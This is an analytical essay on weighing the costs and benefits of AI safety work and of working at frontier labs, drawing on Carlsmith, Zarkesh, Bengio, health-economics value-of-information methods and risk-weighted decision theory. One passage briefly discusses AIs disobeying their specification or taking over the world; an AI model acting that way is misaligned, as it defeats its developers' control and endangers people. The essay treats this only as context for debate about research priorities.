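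The marginal effects in this example don't add up to the total. Research adds 6 points to a pause, and a pause adds 7 to research, but together they achieve 9, not 13. If two organisations each truthfully reported their own figure, a funder who added them would overstate the joint benefit by almost half. With overlapping safeguards, adding the marginal effects understates the joint benefit. If two identical safeguards always fail together, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal effect of zero, although removing both would be disastrous.

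Benton describes a similar dependence in policy. He thinks engineers could build the technical means to slow AI progress, but doubts that politicians will agree to a slowdown while nobody outside the companies can see what the most advanced systems do. On this view, much of the value of outside evaluation comes from making a slowdown politically possible. If there is no chance of a slowdown, evaluations lose that part of their value, however good they are.

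### A company that is less bad than its rivals

The effects of a whole company are harder to separate than those of a few projects. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation because frontier companies are unusually well placed to do some good things, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Besides actions that matter in an emergency, these include setting good industry practices, sharing alignment research on frontier models, and advocating suitable regulation. He thinks their value outweighs the company's marginal part in intensifying the race, shortening the time available, and releasing risky systems.

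Zarkesh gives the company credit for much the same things but finds its net effect hard to justify. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by enabling Chinese developers to train their models on its models' outputs, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. Zarkesh considers it a more serious harm that Anthropic's hostile view of its rivals and of China has hampered cooperation. If so, the company's work makes other people's efforts to reach an agreement less likely to succeed, and judging the company by its research output alone overstates its benefit.

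Zarkesh also explains why employees may find this harm hard to see. Much of the case for pushing the frontier is that Anthropic doesn't trust others to lead, so a more favorable view of them would weaken the case for the employees' work. If colleagues share this bias, their errors are correlated, and agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than one person's opinion. Zarkesh became fully aware of the bias only after leaving. People who leave and then talk mainly to critics can also acquire shared biases, so Zarkesh's change of mind doesn't show which view is correct.

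A company can do less harm than its rivals and still do net harm. On LessWrong, one commenter was asked to rate AI companies by their effect on the future per dollar they spend. The commenter's median guess was that if an average company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The commenter thought an AI under Anthropic's control was a little less likely to kill everyone, but that the company still made things worse by adding to the competition. On these figures, moving a dollar from an average AI company to Anthropic gains 25 points, but moving a dollar from outside the AI industry to Anthropic loses 75.

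Anthropic's spending might replace spending by worse companies. If the −75 leaves out effects on rivals, and each dollar Anthropic spends reduces an average lab's spending by d dollars, the net effect is −75 + 100d, which is positive only if d is above 0.75. If Anthropic's presence makes rivals spend more, d is negative and the result is worse than −75. The commenter's remark about competition suggests that the −75 already includes these effects, in which case the 100d should not be added.

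Even if Anthropic is probably less bad than an average lab, it may be worse in expectation. The same commenter thought there was a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic would turn out to be the worst company of all, because its partial attention to safety might create a false sense of security and prevent good regulation. Suppose it has a 60% chance of scoring −75 and a 40% chance of scoring −150. Its median score is still −75, but its expected score is −105, which is worse than an average lab's.

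The commenter offered these scores as guesses, not measurements. They are useful mainly for distinguishing claims that sound alike. Mowshowitz adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. A company that lowered the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 28% could even be net positive and still fall short.

### What one employee adds

An employee's marginal effect differs from the company's. Carlsmith says working at a harmful institution is usually harmful because, as a first approximation, an employee should expect to be an "additional multiplier/strengthener of whatever vector that institution represents". He adds that the direction of a person's own work can outweigh this.

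In symbols, his point is that an employee's marginal effect is mV + w, where V is the company's net benefit while she works there, m is the proportion by which she strengthens everything it does, and w is the separate effect of her own work. If V is −100 and she makes the company one thousandth more effective, the first term is −0.1. If her safety research is worth 0.3, her overall effect is +0.2, so she does good even though the company does harm. With the same m, if V is +100 and her research gives false assurance worth −0.3, her overall effect is −0.2.

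For this reason Carlsmith doesn't think the sign of Anthropic's effect settles his own choice. He says he knows several safety-focused people at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he thinks their work is good in expectation and that they are right to do it. He has a similar intuition about people at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger. The arithmetic supports him, but it makes his conclusion depend on w, and his evidence about w is mainly intuition about people he knows. Those people are unlikely to be typical, and he acknowledges the need to adjust for bias.

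How much V matters depends on the job. Zarkesh trained models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Such work makes the whole company more effective and has little separate safety benefit, so m is relatively large and w is small. Losing confidence in the company was therefore close to losing confidence in the job. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the specification of how its model Claude should think and behave, and w could be much larger for that work.

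The effect of a better specification could also be small. Carlsmith discusses the objection that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their specification, and that a better specification does nothing about those. He is sympathetic to the argument that forbidding an AI to take over the world is easy and getting it to obey is the hard part. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were flawed, and partly because the content of a specification may affect how well developers can enforce it.

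Other effects of taking the job also belong in w. When someone well known for warning about AI risk joins an AI company, people may trust the company too much, and the new employee may become less free to criticise it. Carlsmith published his reasons partly to limit that excess trust, and agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely except about his own work there. He also admits that his move adds to an already heavy concentration of safety researchers in one place.

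V must also refer to the right period, because a new employee can't strengthen what the company did before she arrived. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic's overall effect has been good but thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI development for the better. Someone who agrees with both views could regret that the company was founded and still find good reasons to join it.

Finally, a positive marginal effect doesn't make the job the best one available. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about his decision was whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. A commenter on his post suggested that he could have had a great impact by lobbying for an international treaty on AI. Carlsmith had partly answered this in the post, arguing that people inside companies can also help restrain AI development, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger. This depends on the company allowing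 them to do so.

### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio's open letter of October 2026 asks lab employees who put safety first to leave. He does not condemn those who stay, and says there are real reasons to stay, but he asks them to consider whether they want to take part in an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. Each American company believes that it must be first because only it will use the technology morally, and many people make the same argument about the United States and China. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build the technology safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate it in time.

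If these arguments are right, V is very negative. Bengio also argues that safety work at a company sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship, which is a reason to think that w is small. When there is a conflict, the safety work that survives will tend to be work that helps ship the model, which belongs in mV. His remaining argument is about the alternative of working for organisations such as his non-profit, LawZero. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's attempt to build AI that is safe by design.

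Carlsmith could accept the first argument and still stay, since he thinks whether the company's net effect is good or bad does not settle whether he should work there. He also shares much of Bengio's alarm, and believes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. The arguments about w and about the alternative job bear more directly on an individual's choice, and their strength varies from person to person. An engineer whose safety work mostly makes a product more reliable has a much stronger reason to leave than a researcher who publishes evidence that the product is dangerous.

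The letter differs from a single resignation because it addresses everyone at once. If one researcher leaves, the lab can replace her and little changes, but if several hundred leave together, the lab may lose much of its ability to notice danger. But a mass departure might also slow the company, alarm the public and provide staff for several independent organisations. These effects are not proportional to the number of people who leave, so an estimate of w for one person cannot show whether the letter does good.

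### Choices that go together

People's choices can be correlated even when they don't communicate. If 300 researchers with similar values and information are considering the same job, and one of them concludes that she should take it, most of the others will probably conclude the same. Carlsmith mentions versions of decision theory on which a person should take such correlations into account. On these theories, the researcher should compare a world in which they all accept with one in which they all decline, even though her choice doesn't cause theirs.

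An invented case shows how this can reverse the verdict. Suppose each of 300 researchers would do 0.2 units of good by joining a company's safety team, but having a large safety team makes the company look trustworthy, which does 100 units of harm. If the other 299 will join whatever one of them does, the harm happens either way, and she adds 0.2 by joining. If all 300 join, they do 60 units of good and 100 of harm, a total of −40. Each of them could correctly calculate that her own marginal effect is positive, even though together they would make things worse.

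The reversal requires enough people to reason alike. If only 50 others reason as she does and the remaining 249 will join anyway, the harm happens whether or not her group of 51 joins, and the group adds 10.2 by joining. So she needs to know how many of the others would decide as she does.

Carlsmith makes essentially this point about the companies themselves. Some people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. They argue that Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants everyone to follow. He replies that some of the racers say they would go ahead regardless, so their choices don't depend on the reasoning that might lead Anthropic to stop. Even so, he thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out on its own.

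Anthropic's rivals may be less set on racing than this assumes. Zarkesh found that they had come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, and points to OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish closely guarded data on how fast its models are improving, without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but notes that OpenAI may also expect to benefit from limits based on such data. If rivals would respond to Anthropic's restraint by holding back too, the case for restraint is stronger on any decision theory, because Anthropic's choice could then causally influence theirs.

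Carlsmith's reply is also less convincing for employees than for companies. The heads of rival AI companies have very different aims, whereas safety researchers often share training, friends and arguments, and many read the same posts before accepting a job. Carlsmith recognises that the question arises for individuals and leaves it open, though his intuition is that at least some of the people he knows are right to work where they do. He could be right about them even if only a few people with unusually valuable roles should join and most others should go elsewhere.

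## Using the probability to decide whether to learn more

Health economists have reported a treatment's probability of net benefit alongside its expected value since the 1990s. They usually advise choosing between treatments by expected value, and using the probability, together with the size of a possible mistake, to decide whether to pay for more research. An AI safety funder can use much of this method.

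### How health economists measure net benefit

A health service has to compare treatments that differ in both effect and cost. Economists often measure the effect in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long patients live with how good their lives are. They then price health at a threshold K, the most that the service is willing to pay for one QALY. If a new treatment adds an average of E QALYs per patient compared with the old one, and costs C more, its expected net benefit is:

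K × E − C

This is the expected value of X, measured against the old treatment. NICE (2026), which assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, has used thresholds of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. At £25,000, a drug that adds half a QALY and costs £10,000 more has a net benefit of £2,500.

Researchers estimate E and C from limited data, so the true net benefit may be negative even if the estimate is positive. For each value of K, the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the probability that K × E − C is above zero, meaning that the treatment is worth its cost. Ben van Hout and colleagues introduced the curve in 1994, and it has since entered official guidance in Britain and expert recommendations in the United States, according to OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019).

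Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues (2006), in *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, drew the curve for a trial of 4,060 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The trial compared drugs meant to restore a normal rhythm with drugs that only control the heart rate. On average, patients on rate control cost $5,077 less to treat and lived 0.08 years longer, or about a month. To see how much chance could have affected these figures, the researchers randomly drew 10,000 new samples from the trial's patients and recalculated the costs and survival for each. The last column of the table follows from the average differences in cost and survival.

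| Price of a year of life | Probability that rate control is worth its cost | Expected net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $5,077 |
| $50,000 | 99.94% | $9,077 |
| $100,000 | 99.42% | $13,077 |

As the price rises, the expected net benefit more than doubles, but the probability falls slightly because patients on rate control died sooner in a few of the samples.

The curve is useful when people disagree about the price, because each person can look up the result for the price they accept. People also disagree about how much risk speeding up AI adds, and that risk can take the place of the price on the curve. Suppose a research project lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but also brings powerful AI forward by 1, 4, 8 or 16 weeks. These four figures are the ends of the ranges that Christiano and Habryka gave for the effect of ChatGPT, and for illustration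 we treat them as equally likely.

| Risk added by a year of acceleration | Probability of net benefit | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100% | 0.13 points |
| 1 point | 75% | 0.06 points |
| 2 points | 50% | −0.08 points |
| 4 points | 25% | −0.36 points |

Two people who disagree about the danger of acceleration could both accept this table and see exactly where their disagreement changes the verdict.

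An acceptability curve does not show how large the benefit is. O'Hagan and Stevens (2002), in *The probability of cost-effectiveness*, point out that the curve can be at 99% even when the benefit is trivial. They also warn against confusing the curve with the share of patients who benefit. In one of their examples, 68.2% of patients do better on the new treatment, but the average net benefit is −1 because some of the others do much worse. A health service should reject this treatment, because it bears the total cost for all its patients and is responsible for their total health.

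Even a very large trial can't measure the share of patients who benefit, because each patient normally gets only one of the treatments. O'Hagan and Stevens give a case in which the distribution of results under each treatment is known exactly and the new treatment is better by 1 on average. The new treatment might help every patient or only 69%, depending on whether the people who do well on one treatment also do well on the other. The average benefit is therefore easier to learn than the probability that an individual benefits. The researcher choosing between testing and drafting had the same difficulty.

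### Claxton's argument

Medical researchers traditionally ask whether a difference between treatments is statistically significant, which usually means that one at least as large would appear less than 5% of the time if the treatments were equally good. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) rejected this test as a guide to decisions. *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* (Dakin and Wordsworth) summarises the argument that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that benefit is, and use the uncertainty mainly to guide decisions about future research.

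One reason is that patients need some treatment today. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance*, a researcher's blog post on Claxton's article, explains that the health service cannot defer choosing between the options. If it waits for proof, its patients get the old treatment in the meantime. Missing a better new treatment also does as much harm as wrongly abandoning a better old one, so the service should not prefer the old treatment by default.

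Dakin and Wordsworth illustrate this with a Scottish trial of 580 couples with unexplained infertility. Compared with doing nothing, insemination produced about six more births per 100 women, at a cost of £5,604 per extra birth. The difference in births narrowly missed statistical significance. An analyst who treated it as zero for that reason would recommend doing nothing, which is cheaper. But if a birth is worth at least £10,000, the lowest value in the surveys that Dakin and Wordsworth cite, insemination has the higher expected net benefit.

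The argument assumes that a health service can reverse a decision at little cost. Dakin and Wordsworth also discuss a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear, in which the steroids cost £347 per extra child cured. At a threshold of £1,000 per cure, the expected net benefit was positive, but the researchers could be at most 65% sure that steroids improved the chance of a cure, and by another measure of health the steroids did slightly worse than a placebo. Because introducing a drug and later withdrawing it both cost money, Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that a service might offer such a treatment only to patients who take part in further research.

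NICE has not followed Claxton strictly either. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), when a medicine's cost per QALY fell within the old threshold range of £20,000 to £30,000, NICE also considered how uncertain the evidence was.

### When the best choice is unlikely to be the best option

With more than two options, the one with the highest expected net benefit can have a low probability of being best. Barton, Briggs and Fenwick (2008) showed in *Optimal cost-effectiveness decisions* that it may never be the most likely to be best, whatever the threshold.

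In *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, Epstein (2019) gives an example with seven treatments for varicose veins, labelled A to G. Treatment D has the highest expected net benefit at every threshold above £5,857 per QALY, but above £65,000 treatment F is most likely to be best. At £20,000, F has only the fourth-highest average. It comes first in 33% of simulations but fifth or lower in more than a quarter. Treatment C comes first in only 4% of simulations, but it has the second-highest average because it is nearly always good.

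Correlation between the options affects these probabilities even when nothing about any single option changes. Suppose a funder can support one of three projects. A steady project is certain to do 1 unit of good. Two bold projects each have an even chance of doing 1.5 units and otherwise do nothing, so each has an expected value of 0.75. (In the table, bold projects that tie for first place share the probability equally.)

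| How the bold projects are related | Chance that the steady project is best | Chance that each bold project is best |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 50% | 25% |
| They are independent | 25% | 37.5% |
| Exactly one of them succeeds | 0% | 50% |

The steady project has the highest expected value in every row. In the last row, one of the bold projects is certain to turn out better, but the funder should still choose the steady one if she can't find out which bold project will succeed. The last row might describe a case where one bold project works only if future AI systems resemble today's language models, and the other works only if they don't.

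Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, found that acceptability curves become hard to use when there are many options. Among 37 strategies for breast cancer screening, one had the highest expected net benefit at some thresholds but less than a 20% chance of being the best. They recommend also plotting each option's expected loss, the average amount by which it falls short of whichever option turns out best. An option that is probably not the best may still be only slightly worse than the best.

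### The value of perfect information

Suppose a funder must accept or reject a project. With her present information, she accepts it if E[X] is positive and otherwise rejects it and gets zero, so her expected result is max(E[X], 0), the larger of the two. If she could learn X before deciding, she would accept the project only in the cases where X is above zero, and her expected result would be E[max(X, 0)]. The value of perfect information is the difference:

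E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

For a project that is certain to either help or harm, E[max(X, 0)] is pU, because she collects the benefit in the good cases and avoids the harm in the bad ones. If the expected value is positive, the value of perfect information is therefore:

pU − [pU − (1 − p)D] = (1 − p)D

If the expected value is negative, she would have rejected the project, so the second term is zero and the information is worth pU. In either case, the information is worth the chance that her present choice is wrong times the average loss if it is wrong. If the project may also have no effect, the same reasoning gives bD if she would have accepted the project and aU if she would have rejected it.

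| p | U | D | Expected value | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 55% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 45% | 10 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |

The first two projects have the same probability of net benefit, but information about the second is worth ten times as much. The third is much less likely to be a mistake than the first, yet information about it is worth more than twice as much. Barton and colleagues found that when several treatments are compared, the value of perfect information can likewise rise while the chance of a wrong decision falls.

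The value of perfect information varies widely between studies. *Cost-effectiveness of linezolid to ventilator-associated pneumonia in Colombia* gives an antibiotic a 99% chance of being the best option and a mean net benefit of $1,048 per patient. Perfect information would be worth only $2.22 per patient, or about $22,000 for the whole country over ten years, so more research is not worthwhile. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compares programmes for young offenders. In each of 10,000 simulations, the researchers calculated how much better the best programme did than the programme with the highest average across all simulations. The difference averaged €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 who were eligible. For the infertility trial, Dakin and Wordsworth estimated the value at £11.4 million, using a threshold of £10,000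 per birth, even though they already had a clear recommendation.

These figures are upper limits, because no study removes all uncertainty. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) also defines the value of learning one unknown quantity perfectly, and the value of the data that a particular study would collect. The earlier project has a 60% chance of gaining 1, a 39% chance of losing 1, and a 1% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is −0.79, so a funder would reject it. Learning its exact outcome beforehand would be worth 0.60. Learning only whether it would lose 100 would be worth 0.21, because the funder would go ahead in the 99% of cases where it would not.

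### Whether to fund a project now or study it first

A funder is considering the second project in the table, which has a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Suppose one unit is the good she could do by spending $1 million elsewhere, and X already accounts for the project's cost. She should pay at most $4.5 million to learn for certain whether the project would do good or harm.

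A realistic study might give the right answer 70% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. If she funds the project only after a favourable result, the probability of the benefit is 0.55 × 0.7, or 38.5%, and the probability of the harm is 0.45 × 0.3, or 13.5%. The expected value is then 2.5, compared with 1 if she funds it immediately.

| Accuracy of the study | Expected value if she follows the result | Value of the study |
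|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 55% | 1.0 | 0 |

A study that is right 55% of the time would not help the funder decide. After an unfavourable result, the project would still have an even chance of being good, so she would have no reason to reject it. Before paying for research, a funder should therefore ask which result would change her mind.

Waiting for a study can reduce expected value by more than the study costs. If the project would have only half its effect, good or bad, by the time the 70% study is finished, the expected value of studying first falls from 2.5 to 1.25. That is only 0.25 more than the expected value of funding the project immediately, so the study is worth doing only if it costs less than $250,000. If the project would keep less than 40% of its effect, she should not wait, even if the study is free.

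She might also start the project and study it at the same time. In *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, Griffin (2010) argues that an analysis should include the cost of reversing a decision, and that the decision to fund a treatment and the decision to research it affect each other. A funder can stop paying for a team of evaluators if their tests turn out to give false reassurance, but she cannot withdraw a training method once companies have adopted it. She therefore has more reason to study the training method before funding it, even if both projects have the same probability of net benefit and the same upside and downside.

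Epstein notes that a health service can approve a promising but uncertain treatment alongside an established one to learn from using it. A small grant to an unusual safety project can be worthwhile for the same reason, even if its direct expected value is slightly negative. This holds only if the harm at that scale is small and the results would affect a larger decision.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

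A clinical trial tests the same treatment on many patients. As Griffin explains, it assigns them to groups at random and uses one group to estimate what would have happened to the other. AI safety researchers can do something similar for parts of a question. For example, they can repeatedly test whether a training method makes models more capable. But they can't randomly assign some worlds to have Anthropic and others not to, so they also have to guess how accurate a study of Anthropic's effect on the world would be. Even good research on part of the question may leave it unclear whether the whole project helps or harms.

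A health service also makes many separate decisions. NICE evaluates around 70 medicines a year, and its mistakes about a heart drug and an antibiotic will mostly have different causes, so they tend to average out. Treating more patients with the same drug does not have this effect, because if researchers have overestimated its average benefit, the error applies to everyone who takes it. Many AI safety projects depend on the same few conditions, so a funder who follows Claxton's rule has less assurance that her good and bad choices will balance out.

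In the formula, information never has a negative value, because a funder can ignore what she learns. But she can't stop other people from using it. If a study finds that a safety method also makes models much more capable, a cautious funder may drop the method while a company hurries to adopt it. Researchers may also have to develop a method before they can study it, which could cause some of the harm they want to measure. If the 70% study had a 20% chance of causing 10 units of harm in this way, the expected harm of 2 units would exceed the 1.5 units she gains from a better decision. She should then decide without the study or look for a safer way to learn the same thing.

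## Reasons to avoid likely harm even at a cost in expected value

Suppose a funder has learned all she can about a project, and it still has a 55% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 45% chance of doing 0.9 units of harm. The expected value is 0.55 − 0.405 = 0.145, so someone who goes by expected value would fund it, but many people would hesitate to take a 45% chance of making things worse.

Some reasons for hesitating are doubts about the estimates. Applicants tend to overrate their own projects, some harms are irreversible, and a scandal can damage a whole field. These considerations belong in the estimates of how likely the benefits and harms are and how large they would be. A funder who lowers her estimate because applicants are optimistic, and then demands an extra margin of safety for the same reason, counts their optimism twice. The harder question is whether the chance of harm should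 count for more even when the estimates include everything relevant.

The best argument for avoiding likely harm, even when this lowers expected value, starts from a gap in the usual case for maximizing expected value. Someone who cares only about consequences knows which outcomes are better, but this doesn't tell her how to choose when she is unsure which will follow. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second has the higher expected value, but it seems quite rational to choose the first. Over ten thousand trips, she would very probably see more birds at the second reserve. But there will be only one transition to advanced AI, so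 later gambles may never make up for one that goes wrong. The people a project harms may also not be the people it helps, in which case a good average doesn't compensate those it harms.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the leading theory on which Sheila's choice is rational. Ordinary expected value equals the value of the worst outcome plus each successive improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that improvement. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the same sum, except that a function R first transforms each probability. R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R rises continuously in between. If R(p) is lower than p, the person gives possible improvements less weight than their probability and is risk-averse.

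With the function R(p) = p², the project above is worth:

−0.9 + 0.55² × (1 + 0.9) = −0.9 + 0.575 ≈ −0.33

Squaring the 55% probability of the good outcome gives that outcome a weight of about 30% and leaves about 70% for the bad one. This is like imagining two independent attempts and counting only the worse result, which is good only if both attempts go well. Squaring also raises the break-even probability from 47% to 69%.

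The sizes of the benefit and harm still matter. With this function, the break-even probability is the square root of D/(U + D), which is 71% if the benefit and harm are equal but only 30% if the benefit is ten times as large. Under Buchak's theory, a person can therefore reject a gamble with a positive expected value, but she can't judge by the probability of net benefit alone. Very little risk aversion is enough to justify Sheila's choice. Pettigrew calculates that it takes an exponent of just over 1.03, where 1 is risk-neutral and 2 is squaring.

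### Risk to the world and risk in one's own contribution

A person can apply this weighting to the value of the world or to the difference she makes, and the results can differ greatly. The earlier project, for example, lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% and has no other effects. Suppose survival is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0.

If she applies the cautious function R(p) = p² to the state of the world, the project raises the world's value from 0.80² to 0.81², a gain of about 0.016, which is 60% more than the project's expected value of 0.01. If she applies the same function to her own contribution, which has only a 1% chance of making any difference, the project is worth 0.01², or one hundredth of its expected value.

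Aversion to bad outcomes for the world doesn't always favour such work. If the chance of survival is only 30%, raising it to 31% is worth 0.006 with the same function, which is less than the expected value. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) also says that this kind of risk aversion can count for or against work to prevent catastrophes. The other kind, which the paper calls difference-making risk aversion, gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action does harm or nothing. Only this kind gives the probability of net benefit a role of its own, because that probability also concerns the difference the work makes.

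### How existential-risk projects fare

Rethink Priorities has tested both kinds on four imaginary projects to reduce existential risk. The projects are not specific to AI. Two are "risky", with larger expected effects but a lower chance of having any effect and more doubt about whether it would be good. The other two are "conservative". In each pair, one project's effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years and the other's last 100 to 1,000. Besides expected value, the study uses four models:

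- **DMREU** applies Buchak's weighting to the difference a project makes.
- **WLU**, or weighted linear utility, also looks at the difference made, but gives harms extra weight according to their size.
- **EDM**, or expected difference made, counts any reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a benefit. Since nobody knows how large the reduction is, or whether it is really an increase, the model takes many estimates and gives extra weight to the worst.
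- **REU** applies Buchak's weighting to the state of the world. The bad states are combinations of an existential catastrophe and immense suffering among farmed hens and shrimp.

EDM includes ambiguity aversion, which is extra caution when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. The study also adds it to REU. Laura Duffy's report gives the results per $1,000 in powers of ten, so a score of 3 means a gain of 1,000 units and −3 means a loss of 1,000. The units differ between models, so scores are comparable only within a row. The last column is for a charity that distributes malaria nets.

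| Model | Risky, long-lasting | Conservative, long-lasting | Risky, shorter | Conservative, shorter | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| DMREU, moderate | −5.3 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| WLU, moderate | −5.4 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | −5.1 | 4.4 | −3.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
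| REU, moderate | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| REU, higher ambiguity aversion | −4.2 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

(Another version of the table puts the two conservative projects closer to zero under WLU, at −2 and 0.)

All four projects turn negative under DMREU and WLU. In both models, a project gains value only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, which is very unlikely, and the chance that it causes one gets extra weight. A risk-neutral person would trade a certain rescue of 10 people for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. According to Rethink Priorities, someone only slightly more cautious, who would need at least a 3% chance, should reject all four projects under DMREU. If caution is modeled by raising probabilities to a power, this corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, much milder than squaring.

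An example is the $8 billion AI project in the think tank's calculator, which has a 1.9% chance of producing a benefit U and a 0.8% chance of doing harm 30% as large. Squaring reduces the benefit's weight from 1.9% to 0.04% but doubles the harm's weight to 1.6%, because it makes a small chance of the best outcome count for less and a small chance of the worst outcome count for more. The project's value falls from +1.65% of U to about −0.45%. It becomes negative once the exponent is a little above 1.4. Almost all of the calculator's own risk-averse settings also give this project a negative value.

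The conservative projects do better under EDM and REU, where their value stays positive throughout. The risky ones turn negative only with strong ambiguity aversion, because on some plausible estimates they raise the risk. In these models, then, the main concern is how likely a project is to backfire, and a low chance of success is not enough to make its value negative. An AI safety technique that might give labs false assurance is probably more like the risky projects, and a well-understood security measure is probably more like the conservative ones.

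The verdict therefore depends heavily on what counts as making a difference. Duffy suggests that the right answer may lie between the models, because a project may deserve credit for a contribution that is necessary but not sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. Under DMREU, a project gets no credit for this kind of contribution, although it is probably how most safety work would help, if it helped at all.

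In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among causes, including AI safety, without settling on one attitude to risk. Its model uses eight risk profiles, ranging from plain expected value to significant extra weight on avoiding harm. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* mentions that the model lowers a cause's estimated effectiveness as the cause receives more money, without distinguishing between projects becoming less likely to succeed and projects becoming more likely to backfire.

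### Refusing to improve the odds

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with pure benevolence, by which they mean preferring whatever is better for the world. Suppose that the world will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and that someone can take an action with the following effects:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
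| Value without the action | 0 | 10 |
| Value with the action | 11 | 1 |
| Difference made | +11 | −9 |

Suppose the world has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10 without an action, and an even chance of being worth 1 or 11 with it. The action stochastically dominates inaction, meaning that the chance of reaching any given level of value is at least as high with the action, and for some levels higher. But suppose also that the action would turn the 0 into 11 and the 10 into 1. Someone who counts harm double then values the action at ½ × 11 − ½ × 2 × 9 = −3.5 and refuses, preferring the worse prospect for the world because the action might do harm.

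AI safety work often resembles insurance. It does the most good if AI would otherwise have gone badly, and the most harm, by delaying benefits, if AI would have gone well anyway. Refusing such work because one will probably regret the delay is like refusing fire insurance because the house probably won't burn down. This argument against refusing is weaker for work whose harms would come when things are already going badly, as the harms of false assurance might.

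*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the objection further. Almost any action slightly changes the weather, so it may prevent one tornado and cause another. Suppose an action leaves the overall chance of a tornado at 50% but changes the circumstances in which one occurs. The world's prospects are the same either way, but someone who counts harm double would decline to act, because the action is as likely to cause a tornado as to prevent one. The post points out that such side effects could be much larger than the effects people intend, so this attitude may rule out nearly everything except inaction.

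Counting harm more heavily than good also favours whatever is already happening. Suppose founding an AI lab would have an even chance of doing 11 units of good or 9 of harm. Someone who counts harm double would value founding it at 5.5 − 9 = −3.5. If the lab already exists, closing it has an even chance of preventing 9 units of harm or losing 11 of good, which she would value at 4.5 − 11 = −6.5. She would therefore oppose both founding the lab and closing it. This is a serious problem for a view meant to guide decisions about AI, where people disagree about what counts as doing nothing.

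### How cautious people can do worse together

The second argument from Greaves and colleagues concerns two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing 0.1 lives. Each risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both go ahead, exactly one will succeed. With R(p) = p², each person values the risky project at ¼ × 4 = 1 and the safe one at 1.9, so both choose the safe one. Together they do the equivalent of saving 3.8 lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

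Benevolent people sometimes fail to coordinate because they are wrong about each other's plans, but even if Rio and Renzo know everything relevant about each other, neither has a reason to change. Greaves and colleagues prove that this can't happen if everyone maximises expected value and shares the same values and beliefs. Some plan has the highest expected value, and nobody can do better by departing from it if everyone else follows it. Greaves and colleagues admit that the argument against cautious preferences is not conclusive, because one could insist that benevolent people are sometimes bound to defeat their own purpose.

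The loss grows with the number of people. Suppose 100 funders each consider a project like the one at the start of this section, and the results are independent. Each funder values her project at −0.33 and declines. Together the projects would have an expected value of 14.5 and about a 93% chance of doing good overall. A single funder with the same attitude to risk who considered them as one package would value it at about +9 and accept.

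This assumes that the 100 results are independent. If one common cause decides them all, the same funder would value the package at −33. Many AI safety projects depend on the same conditions, so individual caution may lose the field less value than it loses Rio and Renzo.

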